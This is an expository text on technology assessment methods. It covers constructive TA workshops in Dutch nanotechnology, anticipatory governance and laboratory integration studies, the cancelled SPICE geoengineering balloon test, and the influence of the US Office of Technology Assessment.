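Van Merkerk first used about 20 interviews and a large body of documents to identify the scientists, companies and others in the field and trace how they had entered it. He then wrote two three-page texts, one on the field's history and one on the science, so that an insurer would not arrive knowing far less than a chemist. He also sorted the people he identified into insiders and outsiders. Insiders, such as scientists and companies, work to make the technology succeed, while outsiders, such as doctors and insurers, see it as one of several ways to solve a problem.

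Each participant then built a socio-technical scenario with van Merkerk in an interview of one to two hours. These scenarios are stories of how a technology and the society around it might shape each other. Each one described how people might be using the devices in 2010 and which technical, economic, political and cultural forces would help or hinder them. The exercise produced 54 scenarios.

In other NanoNed exercises the analyst wrote the scenarios. Te Kulve (2011), in *Anticipatory Interventions and the Co-Evolution of Nanotechnology and Society*, studied a "waiting game" in food packaging. Producers and retailers hesitated to invest in nanotechnology because they did not know how consumers or regulators would react, and as long as everyone hesitated, nobody found out. He wrote three stories about how this might end:

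- Companies and academics collaborate, but only on a few specialised applications, and the larger promise of nanotechnology fades.
- Worries about health lead to the prospect of strict regulation. Small companies leave the field, while large ones welcome the rules because they reduce uncertainty, and proceed cautiously.
- A few entrepreneurs form a consortium and persuade consumer organisations and risk researchers to join, with the argument that this will give them some influence over the products. The consortium gains legitimacy and attracts more research money, and pharmaceutical companies become interested as well.

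These stories have to be plausible enough for developers to take seriously. They also have to include what developers tend to overlook, because people promoting a technology often see society mainly as a set of barriers to it.

Van Merkerk then held four afternoon workshops of 12 or 13 people each. About 90 percent of those he invited came. Of the 50 participants, 31 came from companies or university research. The others included five health professionals, three policymakers, two insurers and two venture capitalists. A patient-oriented institution took part, but no patients or consumers did. Two workshops consisted of insiders and two were mixed. In one of each kind, two participants presented their scenarios for the group to discuss. In the other two, participants voted on which issues to discuss, choosing from those on which their scenarios differed most.

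At the mixed workshop on 1 February 2006, the participants chose from ten such issues. The most popular, with eight votes, was what the real market would be in 2010. The privacy of genetic information received no votes. After two rounds of discussion, the participants listed more than fifty possible products in ten minutes. Each then chose a favourite, and the group scored these from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability, without having to agree. In one of the mixed discussions, a health professional complained that they could never reach the right person at an insurance company, and the insurer at the table proposed that they work out the savings from a new test together.

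### What the participants did afterwards

Van Merkerk phoned all the participants two months later, when their first enthusiasm had worn off. He had asked them to reread their scenarios, and he now asked whether they would change them. He also asked whether they had started anything new, and pressed them for examples and on whether the workshop was really the cause.

| When | What participants reported | Share |
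|---|---|---|
| End of the workshop | Wanted some kind of follow-up | 98% |
| End of the workshop | Expected it to affect their work | Over 70% |
| Two months later | Would change their scenario, at least in its details | 85% |
| Two months later | Now took more parties or more aspects into account | 75% |
| Two months later | Told colleagues a different story about the technology | Over 70% |
| Two months later | Looked differently at collaboration | About 50% |
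| Two months later | Had started something new | A few people |

The few who had acted had arranged to meet another participant or had taken an idea further inside their own organisation. No insider had started anything with an outsider. About a quarter of those who now took more into account, or roughly a fifth of all participants, had changed their strategy, but the change could be as modest as a plan to involve the government. Participants also rarely thought further ahead than before, although CTA is supposed to encourage anticipation.

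One scientist was full of plans on the train home but carried out none of them back in the laboratory. Another explained that changes would have to wait for new projects. Van Merkerk therefore thought that some action might come later. He also thought that people pick up a general understanding from other professions more readily than practical advice. More than a year afterwards, the lab-on-a-chip researcher Albert van den Berg told him that a company spun off from his own group was working with a health insurer. The workshops had not directly caused this, but van den Berg said they had taught him why other interested parties were important.

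Van Merkerk documented plenty of influence at the first level, knowledge and debate, but very little at higher levels. The rest of the NanoNed programme gives no strong reason to revise this. For *Constructive TA of newly emerging technologies* (2012), Parandian also interviewed people after his workshops. They recognised that they had been free to think beyond their own interests, though some found this easier than others. The organisers of the programme thought workshops were less successful when participants had little at stake. They also thought it was too early to see better technology, and that nobody could credit it to the workshops if it appeared.

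### What action research can show without a comparison group

This was action research, in which researchers intervene in the situation they are studying. Van Merkerk invited the participants, ran the exercise and then asked them how it had affected them, which may have encouraged polite answers. The field was also developing quickly, and participants could have learned from other sources during the two months. If he had phoned 50 similar people who had attended no workshop, and 30 percent of them had also begun to consider more parties, the workshops would account for about 45 of the 75 percentage points. Without such a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the workshops' true effect was nearer 70 points or 10.

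Van Merkerk compared the four workshops and found that the mixed ones produced somewhat more change than those with insiders only. In the insider workshop with scenario presentations, only about 40 percent of participants said that they now took more into account, but that is about five people out of a dozen or so, and a single argument had taken up a third of the afternoon. The mixed groups also included different people, and a doctor or an insurer who was new to the technology may have had more to learn.

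Some of his findings are more reliable. He could trace ideas from the workshop transcripts to the phone interviews two months later. For example, the importance of health insurers came up in the discussions, in the questionnaires participants filled in that day, and in the interviews, where nine people from different workshops mentioned it. This is reasonable evidence that they learned it at the workshops. The lack of action is also believable, because politeness and enthusiasm would have led people to exaggerate how much they had done.

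### Talk and investment

Critics could fairly say that CTA in NanoNed changed what people said much more than what they spent money on. The protein-food meetings had more effect, most likely because of their timing. The companies and ministries behind them were looking for research to fund, so the discussion came just before a decision. Van Merkerk's participants had no joint decision to make, and many were in the middle of existing projects. If this is right, organisers should hold workshops shortly before a budget or a design is settled. An AI company that begins a new model every few months offers more opportunities to do this than a university group with a four-year grant, provided that it lets outsiders in.

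NanoNed did influence one kind of funding decision, whether to pay for assessment. Its successor, NanoNextNL, included a technology assessment programme from 2011. The University of Twente's *CTA Toolbox*, a 2015–2016 project, collected methods for scientists who wanted to assess their own research but did not know how. The university still lists CTA among its research interests, alongside separate work on AI and other algorithmic decision-making. Teachers have also adapted the workshops for engineering students, who play the interested parties using techniques from improvised theatre.

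### Who sets the terms

Genus and Coles (2005), in *On constructive technology assessment and limitations on public participation in technology assessment*, considered CTA promising but looked for its limits in debates about new and controversial technologies. Genus (2006), in *Rethinking constructive technology assessment as democratic, reflective, discourse*, argued that CTA should rest on democratic principles, and that treating it as a form of discussion would make it easier to see what restricts the role of non-experts.

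Schot's own cases support this concern. Users and citizens took no part in most of the Sustainable Technology Programme. Only businesses could provide lasting funds, so the managers concentrated on technical options that would attract them. In 1996, the Dutch government opened a year of public debate on whether the port of Rotterdam needed to expand. Senior officials and industry representatives withheld their comments until the open discussions had finished, and 71 percent of the participants who answered a survey thought citizens had little influence on the outcome. The government still decided to build the new harbour, but it also ordered studies of the consequences and of whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere. Schot believes it would never have ordered these studies without the debate.

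The NanoNed organisers replied that democracy was not CTA's main goal and that it was inappropriate to criticise the workshops for lacking it. They argued that public consultations often collect the opinions of people with no power to act on them, whereas CTA invites people who can change a technology. This defence is reasonable only if those people then act, and most of the scientists and companies in van Merkerk's workshops did not. Leaving out affected groups can also influence what participants discuss. Genetic privacy might have received at least one vote if patients had taken part.

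Van Merkerk's transcripts suggest that insiders benefit from having outsiders in the workshop. In the insider workshops, participants spent much of their time on technical feasibility and guessed at what doctors or insurers would want. In the mixed workshops they could ask them directly, and they moved on to questions such as who would pay for a test. But doctors and insurers have power because a product can fail without them, so the workshops don't show that people without such power would get the same hearing.

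Developers also control much of the money. NanoNed's nanotechnologists paid for its assessment programme, and the organisers acknowledged that such work helps a research consortium justify its public funding. The analysts also depended on the developers' goodwill for access. They found that nanotechnologists tended to treat them as a service, and that they had to keep a visible distance from the field to avoid becoming part of it.

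### Agreement and conflict

Another criticism is that seeking consensus can hide disagreement. The protein-food group aimed for consensus, and its members never discussed the values people attach to food, which might have divided them. In Rotterdam, the organisers reported general agreement that the port would be short of about 1,000 hectares by 2018. The non-governmental organisations involved said they had not agreed, because they thought the port companies were using their existing land inefficiently.

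Schot accepts that CTA may provoke conflict earlier than usual, but doesn't see this as a problem where a society has ways of dealing with it. He warns that attempts to settle disputes often separate technical facts from the social assumptions behind them, and leave out alternatives that don't involve the technology. Van Merkerk did not seek consensus either, but his measures of success favoured smooth discussion. He recommended mixed workshops in which participants vote on the issues, partly because these are less likely to end in a long argument. The argument in the insider workshop was about whether complex devices would transform health care or existing technology could already do the job, which is a serious question about direction. One person involved later said he had learned from it.

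Even when participants reach real agreement, it binds only them. In a related French exercise, researchers and local stakeholders worked together to design a field trial of genetically modified vines, and both sides found the collaboration productive. In August 2010, about five years later, opponents of genetic modification destroyed the vines.

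## Anticipatory governance and the studies inside laboratories

Van Merkerk's scientists met doctors and insurers for one afternoon and then went back to projects that were already under way. Some of the social scientists who developed anticipatory governance in the United States in the same decade instead joined laboratories for months and asked researchers about decisions as the researchers were making them.

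### Assessment in real time

The approach began as a complaint that technology assessment came too late. In *Real-time technology assessment* (2002), the science policy scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz argued that parliamentary assessment mostly advised society on how to respond to what scientists had already produced. Federal programmes such as the Human Genome Project paid for studies of their own ethical, legal and social implications, but Guston and Sarewitz thought these had too little connection with research or policy. They wanted social scientists to work beside natural scientists from the outset.

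Their example was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. The US government was spending more than $400 million on it in 2001 and promising sweeping benefits, while the entrepreneur Bill Joy warned that self-replicating machines could bring disaster. Guston and Sarewitz proposed four activities that would run at the same time as the research:

- Historical comparison. Analysts study how people responded to similar technologies. For artificial cells that deliver drugs, they might look at organ transplants, or at genetically modified organisms, which the public judged differently in medicine and in farming.
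- Mapping. They use publications and interviews to find out who is working on what, and where the gaps are.
- Early warning. They track media coverage and public attitudes. Some chemists thought of releasing tiny porous crystals to capture air pollution. A survey might reveal that people were afraid of breathing them in, before anyone had invested much in the idea.
- Assessment and choice. Researchers and members of the public discuss scenarios together, and analysts record what changes as a result.

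Constructive technology assessment already included mapping and dialogue. Guston and Sarewitz added surveys and historical research, and left out its experiments with the technologies.

They also proposed a way to test whether the discussions worked. Analysts would write a scenario of where a laboratory's research was heading, and scientists and lay people would discuss it and develop alternatives. If the technology later resembled one of the alternatives more than the original scenario, this would suggest that the discussion had influenced it. The test works only if the original scenario is a good forecast of what would have happened without the discussion, and Guston and Sarewitz themselves thought that nobody could make such forecasts.

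### Foresight, engagement and integration

Guston later called the larger aim anticipatory governance. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) sets out its three activities, and *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes them in more detail.

Foresight means working out several plausible futures for people to discuss, whereas prediction picks the most likely one and fails if it doesn't arrive. Guston and Sarewitz compared foresight with preparing for hurricanes. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. The comparison makes foresight look a little better than it is, because engineers have long records of what hurricanes do to buildings, and a new technology has no such record.

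Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. The largest American example in nanotechnology was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008, in which lay people in six places considered using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities.

In integration, social scientists and natural scientists work closely together. A 2003 law on nanotechnology research required integration but did not define it. Barben and colleagues argued that the three activities must happen together. For example, the public needs scenarios to discuss, and the social scientists in a laboratory need to know what the public values.

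Guston placed anticipatory governance between two extremes he called "doing" and "banning". He listed licences, liability rules, standards, testing, codes of conduct and public protest as lying between them, and counted the laboratory as a place where governance happens.

Some lawyers and officials now use "anticipatory governance" differently. In *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, Ahern (2025) applies it to regulators who look ahead, run small trials of new rules and learn from them, and she does not require anyone to enter a laboratory.

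The closest relative is responsible innovation, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). It has four dimensions:

- Anticipation: asking what might happen, including what nobody intends.
- Reflexivity: examining one's own assumptions and commitments.
- Inclusion: bringing in people beyond the usual experts.
- Responsiveness: changing course in the light of what the other three reveal.

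The first three correspond roughly to foresight, integration and engagement. Responsiveness adds an explicit requirement that somebody be able and willing to change the project. Like constructive technology assessment, both frameworks leave participants to decide which technologies are desirable. Stilgoe and Guston acknowledge in *Responsible research and innovation* that the underlying ideas are old, but they think the terms became necessary because scientists had largely stopped discussing their social responsibility.

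### A social scientist in the laboratory

The studies closest to controlled experiments belong to the Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), led by Erik Fisher at Arizona State University. Fisher had developed the method during 33 months in a nanoscale engineering laboratory in Colorado and wanted to know whether it would work elsewhere and in less time. The National Science Foundation gave the project $540,000 over three years from April 2009, according to *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a page of the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes.

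Ten doctoral students each joined two laboratories that did similar research, usually in different countries. The stays lasted about 12 weeks. The twenty laboratories were in ten countries across North America, Europe and East Asia, and worked in fields such as genetics, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

The central procedure is a conversation, usually weekly, about a decision a scientist has to make soon. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) describe its four parts in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, and the table illustrates them with an invented chemist.

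| Part | What the social scientist asks about | What the chemist might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A decision coming up | Which solvent to use for the next batch of particles |
| Considerations | What matters in making it | Price, purity and what is already on the shelf |
| Alternatives | Other ways to proceed | A water-based method that takes a day longer |
| Outcomes | The likely results of each | Similar particles and less toxic waste, but a day lost |

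The social scientist goes back and forth between the parts but must not suggest values or solutions. The scientist then checks the notes and corrects any misreading. Over several weeks, the lists of considerations and alternatives tend to get longer.

Fisher calls the process midstream modulation. "Midstream" is the period between funding the research and using its results, and a modulation is a small change of direction. It can happen in three steps. First, habit or an unexamined assumption influences a decision, as when a chemist buys the usual solvent because the group always has. Then the chemist notices this. Finally, the chemist may deliberately choose something else, though many conversations end before this step.

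### What changed in the laboratories

In *STIR*, an annual report to the project's funder, Fisher and Guston (2012) found that many scientists began by denying that they made any decisions. The director of a genetics laboratory told the doctoral student Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of one exercise, another participant in her study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

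Some laboratories also changed what they did. After Daan Schuurbiers, who studied laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States, raised questions about safety in a presentation, several people began wearing lab coats again. One told Schuurbiers that he had already been thinking of doing so and that the presentation had prompted him. The genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. In a third case, a researcher who had dismissed a conversation about disposing of nanomaterials as a waste of time soon stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to ask whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not settle the question, and he concluded that it exposed a gap in policy.

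The clearest change to the research itself was in a British study of dishwasher detergent, in which a scientist wanted to know whether nanoparticles stuck to plates after washing. He had tested the wet part of the cycle and found nothing. The idea of testing the dry part came up during one of the exercises, and when he tested it he found particles on the plates. The finding mattered because people eat from the plates, though a good technical colleague might have suggested the same test.

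Most of this influence is at the first level of the report's scale, knowledge and debate. The disposal practice and the detergent study reach the third level, the design of a project, but only in a very small way. It is unclear how long the changes lasted. A year and a half after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director said that only some had lasted. He thought that changes lasted only if they fitted the graduate student's own research motivations.

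### Why the pairs are not a controlled experiment

Each doctoral student questioned scientists in both laboratories of a pair, so neither laboratory served as a control. The design can show how laboratories in two countries respond to the same method, but not what would have happened in a laboratory without the conversations. The laboratories had also agreed to take part and were not randomly assigned, and the student who ran the exercises judged whether they had worked.

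With the same twenty placements, Fisher could have tossed a coin for each pair of laboratories to decide which one did the exercises and which one was only observed. Suppose that in six of the ten pairs exactly one laboratory changed a practice, and that it was always the one with the exercises. If the exercises had no effect, the chance that all six changes would fall on that side would be 1 in 64. This would be stronger evidence than anecdotes, especially if the person recording the changes did not know which laboratories had done the exercises. Randomising laboratories is feasible, since other researchers have done it to evaluate training in authorship and data management.

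STIR's best evidence comes from the order of events. The disposal practice changed soon after an argument about disposal, and the man who began wearing his lab coat gave the presentation as his reason. These cases are hard to explain without the visitor. The broader shifts in attitude are open to the same doubts as the shifts van Merkerk recorded.

Later studies have stayed small. Yaddanapudi recruited five early-career researchers from a German COVID-19 project for 12 weekly sessions. One dropped out after five weeks, and Yaddanapudi analysed the other four, asking them the same questions before and after the sessions. At first, one participant took the social aspects of the work to mean the security of the facility and keeping friends and family interested. Afterwards, the same person talked about public money and doing research that benefits society. All four came to see more people as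 having a stake in their work, but the recorded changes were mostly in awareness and attitude. Van Merkerk found the same pattern among his workshop participants.

Timing also seems to matter. When one researcher used the method halfway through a clinical trial, the Silver Santé Study, the changes were smaller than in more exploratory research. A trial protocol fixes most decisions in advance, and departing from it can bias the results.

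### The centre at Arizona State University

STIR was part of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which the National Science Foundation set up at Arizona State University in 2005 with $6.2 million for five years. No other institution has tried all three activities together on this scale.

In his 2010 account, Guston credits the centre with several kinds of influence. A workshop on a device for detecting diseases before symptoms appear led the scientists involved to change the focus of their research. Another project helped the city of Phoenix with its long-term plan. The centre's staff also had direct contact with federal bodies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Government Accountability Office, and with officials from Flanders to Japan. Guston does not name a federal policy that changed as a result of these contacts.

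Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the centre, including CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for Award #0531194* to its funder. Even a 2019 assessment of engaged social science among nanoscientists, listed on Arizona State University's *Erik Fisher* page, has Fisher and Guston among its five authors. These insiders know best what happened, but they have an interest in finding that the work was worthwhile.

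Guston acknowledged that although the centre had shown a national citizens' forum was possible, he did not know who would run one to influence policy. The activities needed large, long-term grants, and the programme that paid for the centre was due to end. Scientists and officials would also need incentives to change their habits. He pointed out that universities became much more commercial after a 1980 law let them profit from patents on federally funded research, and that anticipatory governance had no equivalent incentive.

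### The balloon that never flew

The most famous case of anticipation affecting a project was in British research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counteract warming. In 2010 research councils gave about £1.6 million to a project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Scientists at several universities, led by Matthew Watson of Bristol, would investigate whether particles high in the atmosphere could reflect enough sunlight to cool the Earth. Most of the work was in laboratories and on computers.

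For the outdoor part, engineers planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk in October 2011 and pump about two bathtubs of water up to it through a hose. The water could not affect the climate. They wanted to learn how a tethered balloon behaves in the wind so that they could design one that would fly at 20 kilometres.

The councils required the test to pass a stage gate, a point at which a project must meet set criteria before it may proceed. Companies use stage gates to decide whether to continue developing a product. In June 2011 an independent panel chaired by Macnaghten considered the team's evidence on five criteria.

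| Criterion | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| The team had identified the risks and was managing them, and they were acceptable | Met |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team would communicate the project's nature and purpose clearly | More work needed |
| The team had described possible applications and impacts, and would keep them under review | More work needed |
| The team had ways of finding out what the public and interested groups thought | More work needed |

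An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two criteria, and the balloon would have passed.

In September, the plans attracted press attention, and more than 50 organisations signed a letter from the campaigners ETC Group asking the government to cancel the test. The councils postponed it a few days later so the team could consult more widely. Researchers at Cardiff University had meanwhile held discussions with members of the public. Most participants were willing to let the test go ahead, though few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere.

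In May 2012 Watson announced that the test would not happen, for two main reasons. Britain had no agreed rules for outdoor geoengineering experiments. And before the project began, one of its investigators and an adviser to the workshop that led to it had applied for a patent on delivery technology, which raised a possible conflict of interest in publicly funded research. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

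The panel did not cancel the test, but the delay it caused was necessary for the cancellation. If the panel had passed the test on all five criteria in June, the balloon would probably have flown in October, seven months before the patent and the lack of rules led Watson to give up. The patent dispute seems to have been the immediate trigger. The lack of rules was an old problem by then, so it cannot explain the timing on its own. The campaigners' influence is harder to judge. The panel had expressed its reservations three months before their letter, but the councils may have found it easier to act on those reservations once the test was controversial.

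SPICE shows that a funder can build anticipation into a decision in a way that affects the outcome. Here anticipation had influence at the second and third levels, on a funding decision and a project. Much of the account comes from Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, who were close to the events, though the postponement and the cancellation are on the public record.

### Outdoor trials since SPICE

Foley, Guston and Sarewitz (2015), in *Toward the Anticipatory Governance of Geoengineering*, used geoengineering to test their concept of anticipatory governance. Barben and Matzner (2020), in *Anticipatory Governance of Climate Engineering*, distinguished attempts to shape climate engineering research from attempts to judge how well other people's governance anticipates problems.

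Outdoor trials have often been stopped, as SPICE was. Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon and study how it behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the equipment in northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi people, objected along with environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended a halt. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year, researchers from the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study cloud brightening. City officials stopped them within weeks, and the city council refused to let them resume.

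Other trials have gone ahead. Australian scientists have tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking permission and sold credits for the cooling it claimed. Mexico responded by announcing a ban, and the company continued in the United States. Tennessee and Florida have since outlawed geoengineering. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 and planned outdoor tests from 2026.

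Britain also returned to the subject in 2025, when its Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. The agency requires environmental assessments, consultation with local people and oversight by an independent committee, conditions similar to the SPICE criteria. One project, led by Cambridge, would use a balloon to expose mineral dust to the stratosphere and then bring the dust back down.

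Review has therefore stopped or changed individual projects without setting a direction for the field. It has also mostly restrained the people who agreed to it. Harvard set up a committee and took its advice, while Make Sunsets had none.

### Does speculation distract from present harm?

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a pattern of argument in much of the ethics of nanotechnology. An author supposes that a technology might one day be possible, such as an implant that lets people control machines by thought. A sentence or two later, the author treats the implant as coming and concludes that society must urgently decide what to do about it. Nordmann argued that, because ethicists have limited time, these imaginary problems take attention from real ones, such as the particles that workers may be inhaling today.

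The Arizona centre's history gives this some support. The centre had proposed four research themes. When the National Science Foundation awarded it less than half the sum it had initially planned, the centre kept the themes on human enhancement and on privacy and security, and dropped those on environmental health and safety and on equity. It later brought equity back. But other federally funded centres studied the safety of nanomaterials, and a centre for society and nanotechnology might reasonably leave toxicology to them.

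Nordmann's objection applies much less to integration, which deals with scientists' current decisions. In the detergent study, integration drew attention to an exposure that was already happening. Foresight can also lower expectations of a technology, if participants ask how plausible its promises are. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) answers related criticisms, including that nanotechnology was too vague an object to govern and that social scientists who worked so closely with its promoters became complicit in their hubris. He concludes that letting previously excluded people offer their own visions of the future may not solve the problem but can help.

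SPICE is a harder case for Nordmann. The test posed almost no present harm, and nearly all the objections to it concerned the future. Anyone who thinks governance should address only present harms has to accept that the balloon should have flown. Nordmann's alternative to imagining futures is to get better at responding to surprises, through adaptable institutions that learn quickly. That would be enough for a balloon, which engineers can pull down, but it is less reassuring for a technology that is hard to withdraw.

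### Can small changes add up to a trajectory?

Studies inside laboratories do not change the path of a technology. STIR's grant was $180,000 a year, less than a two-thousandth of what the federal government was already spending on nanotechnology in 2001. The method is also modest by design. Flipse and colleagues, who applied it in the biotechnology industry, describe modulation as steering research to include social considerations rather than changing it radically.

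Advocates can reply that laboratories train the scientists who will run companies and advise governments, and that an approach can spread once people see it working. Guston and Sarewitz expected that spread to take decades, as it did for pollution prevention. No study has yet followed STIR's participants long enough to find out whether the approach spreads.

Wynne (2011), in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, welcomed the method but thought that developing it further depended on involving research funders and affected members of the public in similar exercises. This seems right, because a doctoral student can choose a solvent but not the laboratory's purpose. The councils that funded SPICE could decide the purpose of their own grants, but they had no such power over start-ups with private investors. By the 2020s, such companies were among those working on geoengineering outdoors.

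## The record of the US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The British research councils could hold back the SPICE balloon because they were funding it. The US Congress funds far more research than the councils do and also writes laws, and for two decades its own Office of Technology Assessment advised it on both.

### Advice for Congress alone

The idea for the office came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee in the 1960s. He worried about pollution and other side effects of technology and wanted a body that would warn Congress of them early. Industry leaders feared it would become a regulator, and critics called the plan "technology harassment".

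Supporters won the votes by arguing that Congress needed independent expert advice. Congress had to decide whether to pay for projects such as missile defences and a supersonic airliner, but most of its expert advice came from the executive agencies promoting them. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, considers the wish for independent advice the most important reason for the office's creation. The House passed the bill in 1972 by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly divided, and President Nixon signed it that October.

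Members of Congress kept close control of the office. The original bill let the president appoint part of the governing board, but Jack Brooks of Texas persuaded the House to fill it with members of Congress. Under the final act, the Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, and the chairmanship alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director and decided which studies went ahead.

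The act also created a council of outside experts, but the board gave it little to do. When Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, proposed a study of generic drugs to help his subcommittee, the board approved it without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975. Kunkle concludes that the office came to give advice on request and lost the early-warning role that Daddario had intended for it, although Daddario was its first director.

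The staff's independence took longer to establish. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office, describes how board members placed their own aides on the staff in the early years. In 1977 a Republican quit the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation", which Kennedy denied. The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on choosing his own staff even though a senator threatened to halve his budget. John Gibbons, who ran the office from 1979 to 1993, kept it out of party disputes as far as he could, and its reputation improved.

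### From request to publication

*Pharmaceutical R&D*, a 1993 report on the finances of the drug industry, is typical of the office's major studies. Drug prices had worried congressional committees for more than 30 years. Critics accused companies of profiting from publicly funded research, while the companies' supporters pointed to the cost and risk of bringing a drug to market.

A study requested by a committee usually began with informal talks between the committee's staff and the office. The chairman then made a formal request, normally with the support of the committee's senior member from the other party. The office checked that it had the people for the work and that interest was broad and bipartisan. Its director then sent a proposal to the board, which made the final decision.

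A team of about two to six people then did the research with the help of an advisory panel. The drug panel included economists, activists and company officials, some of them liberal and some conservative. Panels met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, nobody sought a consensus among panel members, and the office took full responsibility for the conclusions. The team also held workshops and commissioned papers from contractors.

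Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the board authorised its release. The committee received the report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could then read the full report. Projects cost around half a million dollars each. The drug report took neither side in the dispute over prices, but both sides could use its finding that the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in new drugs.

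Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reports normally listed policy options and left the choice to politicians. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), a review by five staff members, examined how well this worked, using 18 reports and interviews with people in Congress who used them. It was probably franker than a public document would have been. Seven of the 18 reports made recommendations, openly or by implication, and the reviewers found no rule against this. Eight contained little or no analysis of the options they offered, such as estimates of cost or of unintended effects. Project directors said they had mostly developed the options by brainstorming, or by "sitting and thinking".

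Congressional users considered the office the best, or nearly the best, source of policy analysis on technology. Its reports explained problems well but were weaker on the consequences of choosing one solution over another.

### Influence in four cases

The office issued about 750 publications, and much of the evidence for their influence comes from people who were trying to save the office or mourning its closure. In *In Memoriam* (1995), Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who sat on its board, credits it with a part in the debates on the Clean Air Act and other major laws. More detached accounts describe less influence. The New Atlantis lists only a handful of subjects on which a report corresponds directly to a law, and a 1995 article in The Scientist, *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, describes clear, identifiable impact as occasional.

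Four cases cover the range from strong evidence to weak.

| Case | What the office found | What Congress did | Level of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph (lie detector) tests, 1983 | No scientific support for using them to screen personnel | Strictly limited their use by employers in 1988 | 2, with a strong link |
| Social Security Administration's computers, 1994 | The purchase was sound, but the agency had not thought enough about how to use the machines | Saved several hundred million dollars on the plan | 2, with a fairly strong link |
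| Missile defence, 1984 to 1988 | A reliable shield against Soviet missiles was very unlikely | Scaled back the programme | 1, and probably a contribution to 2 |
| Synthetic fuels, early 1980s | Cautions about the federal programme | Abolished the Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1, with no proven link to 2 |

For the polygraph study, the office's staff reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. They found no support for using the test in screening, and concluded that in criminal investigations it did better than chance but made a considerable number of errors. The New Atlantis gives the report much of the credit for the 1988 law, and the Supreme Court has cited the report. The link between the report and the law is strong because the law restricted screening. Trade unions had also campaigned for restrictions, and Congress took five years to act. Such delays were not unusual, and the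 staff review mentions several laws that Congress passed about five years after a report and that clearly showed its influence.

The polygraph was already a mature technology, more than 60 years old, when Congress restricted it, so the law did not steer its development. The law might still count as influence on the technology's trajectory, since it changed how employers across the country could use the device.

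The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions, wanted to spend more than $1 billion over five years on replacing its mainframes. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, told the House that the office's study of the plan had saved an estimated $368 million (Fazio 1995, in *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996*), and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave the Senate the same figure. The study dealt with this one purchase, and Congress made its decision soon afterwards, working from options in the report. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had already criticised the plan and deserves part of the credit. Neither Fazio nor Grassley explained how the figure was calculated, and both were arguing against the office's closure at the time.

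The same two speeches contain the most spectacular claim about the office, that its cautions about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation saved $60 billion. Neither speaker named a report or a vote to support this. Congress had set up the corporation in 1980 to subsidise fuel from coal and oil shale. Oil prices fell in the following years, which made synthetic fuel look like a poor investment regardless of the office's advice. The office would have saved $600 million, more than it cost in its entire existence, if it deserved just 1 percent of the credit, but nothing if Congress would have abolished the corporation anyway. The speeches contain no evidence to show which is true.

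Missile defence is the best documented case. In April 1984, a year after President Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, the office published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract, on weapons in space that might shoot down missiles. Carter concluded that such a defence was too unlikely to work as advertised to be a basis for national policy. The paper had not gone through the office's usual panels and consultation. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw it, but the office refused after three outside reviewers praised it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called those reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence and accused the office of political bias.

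The office followed with a more balanced report in 1985 and a very long one in 1988. The 1988 report concluded that the system would stop "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles at best, and Democrats in Congress used it to argue for cutting the programme. Many had opposed the programme from the start, so the office probably gave them a more authoritative argument but changed few minds.

This was also an unusually early assessment, since nobody had built the system. The office more often worked on problems Congress already faced. Of the 18 reports in the staff review, 13 started from a problem and five from a technology, and the reviewers thought the policy analysis was better in the reports that started from a problem. They suggested that current problems may be easier to analyse than future ones, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

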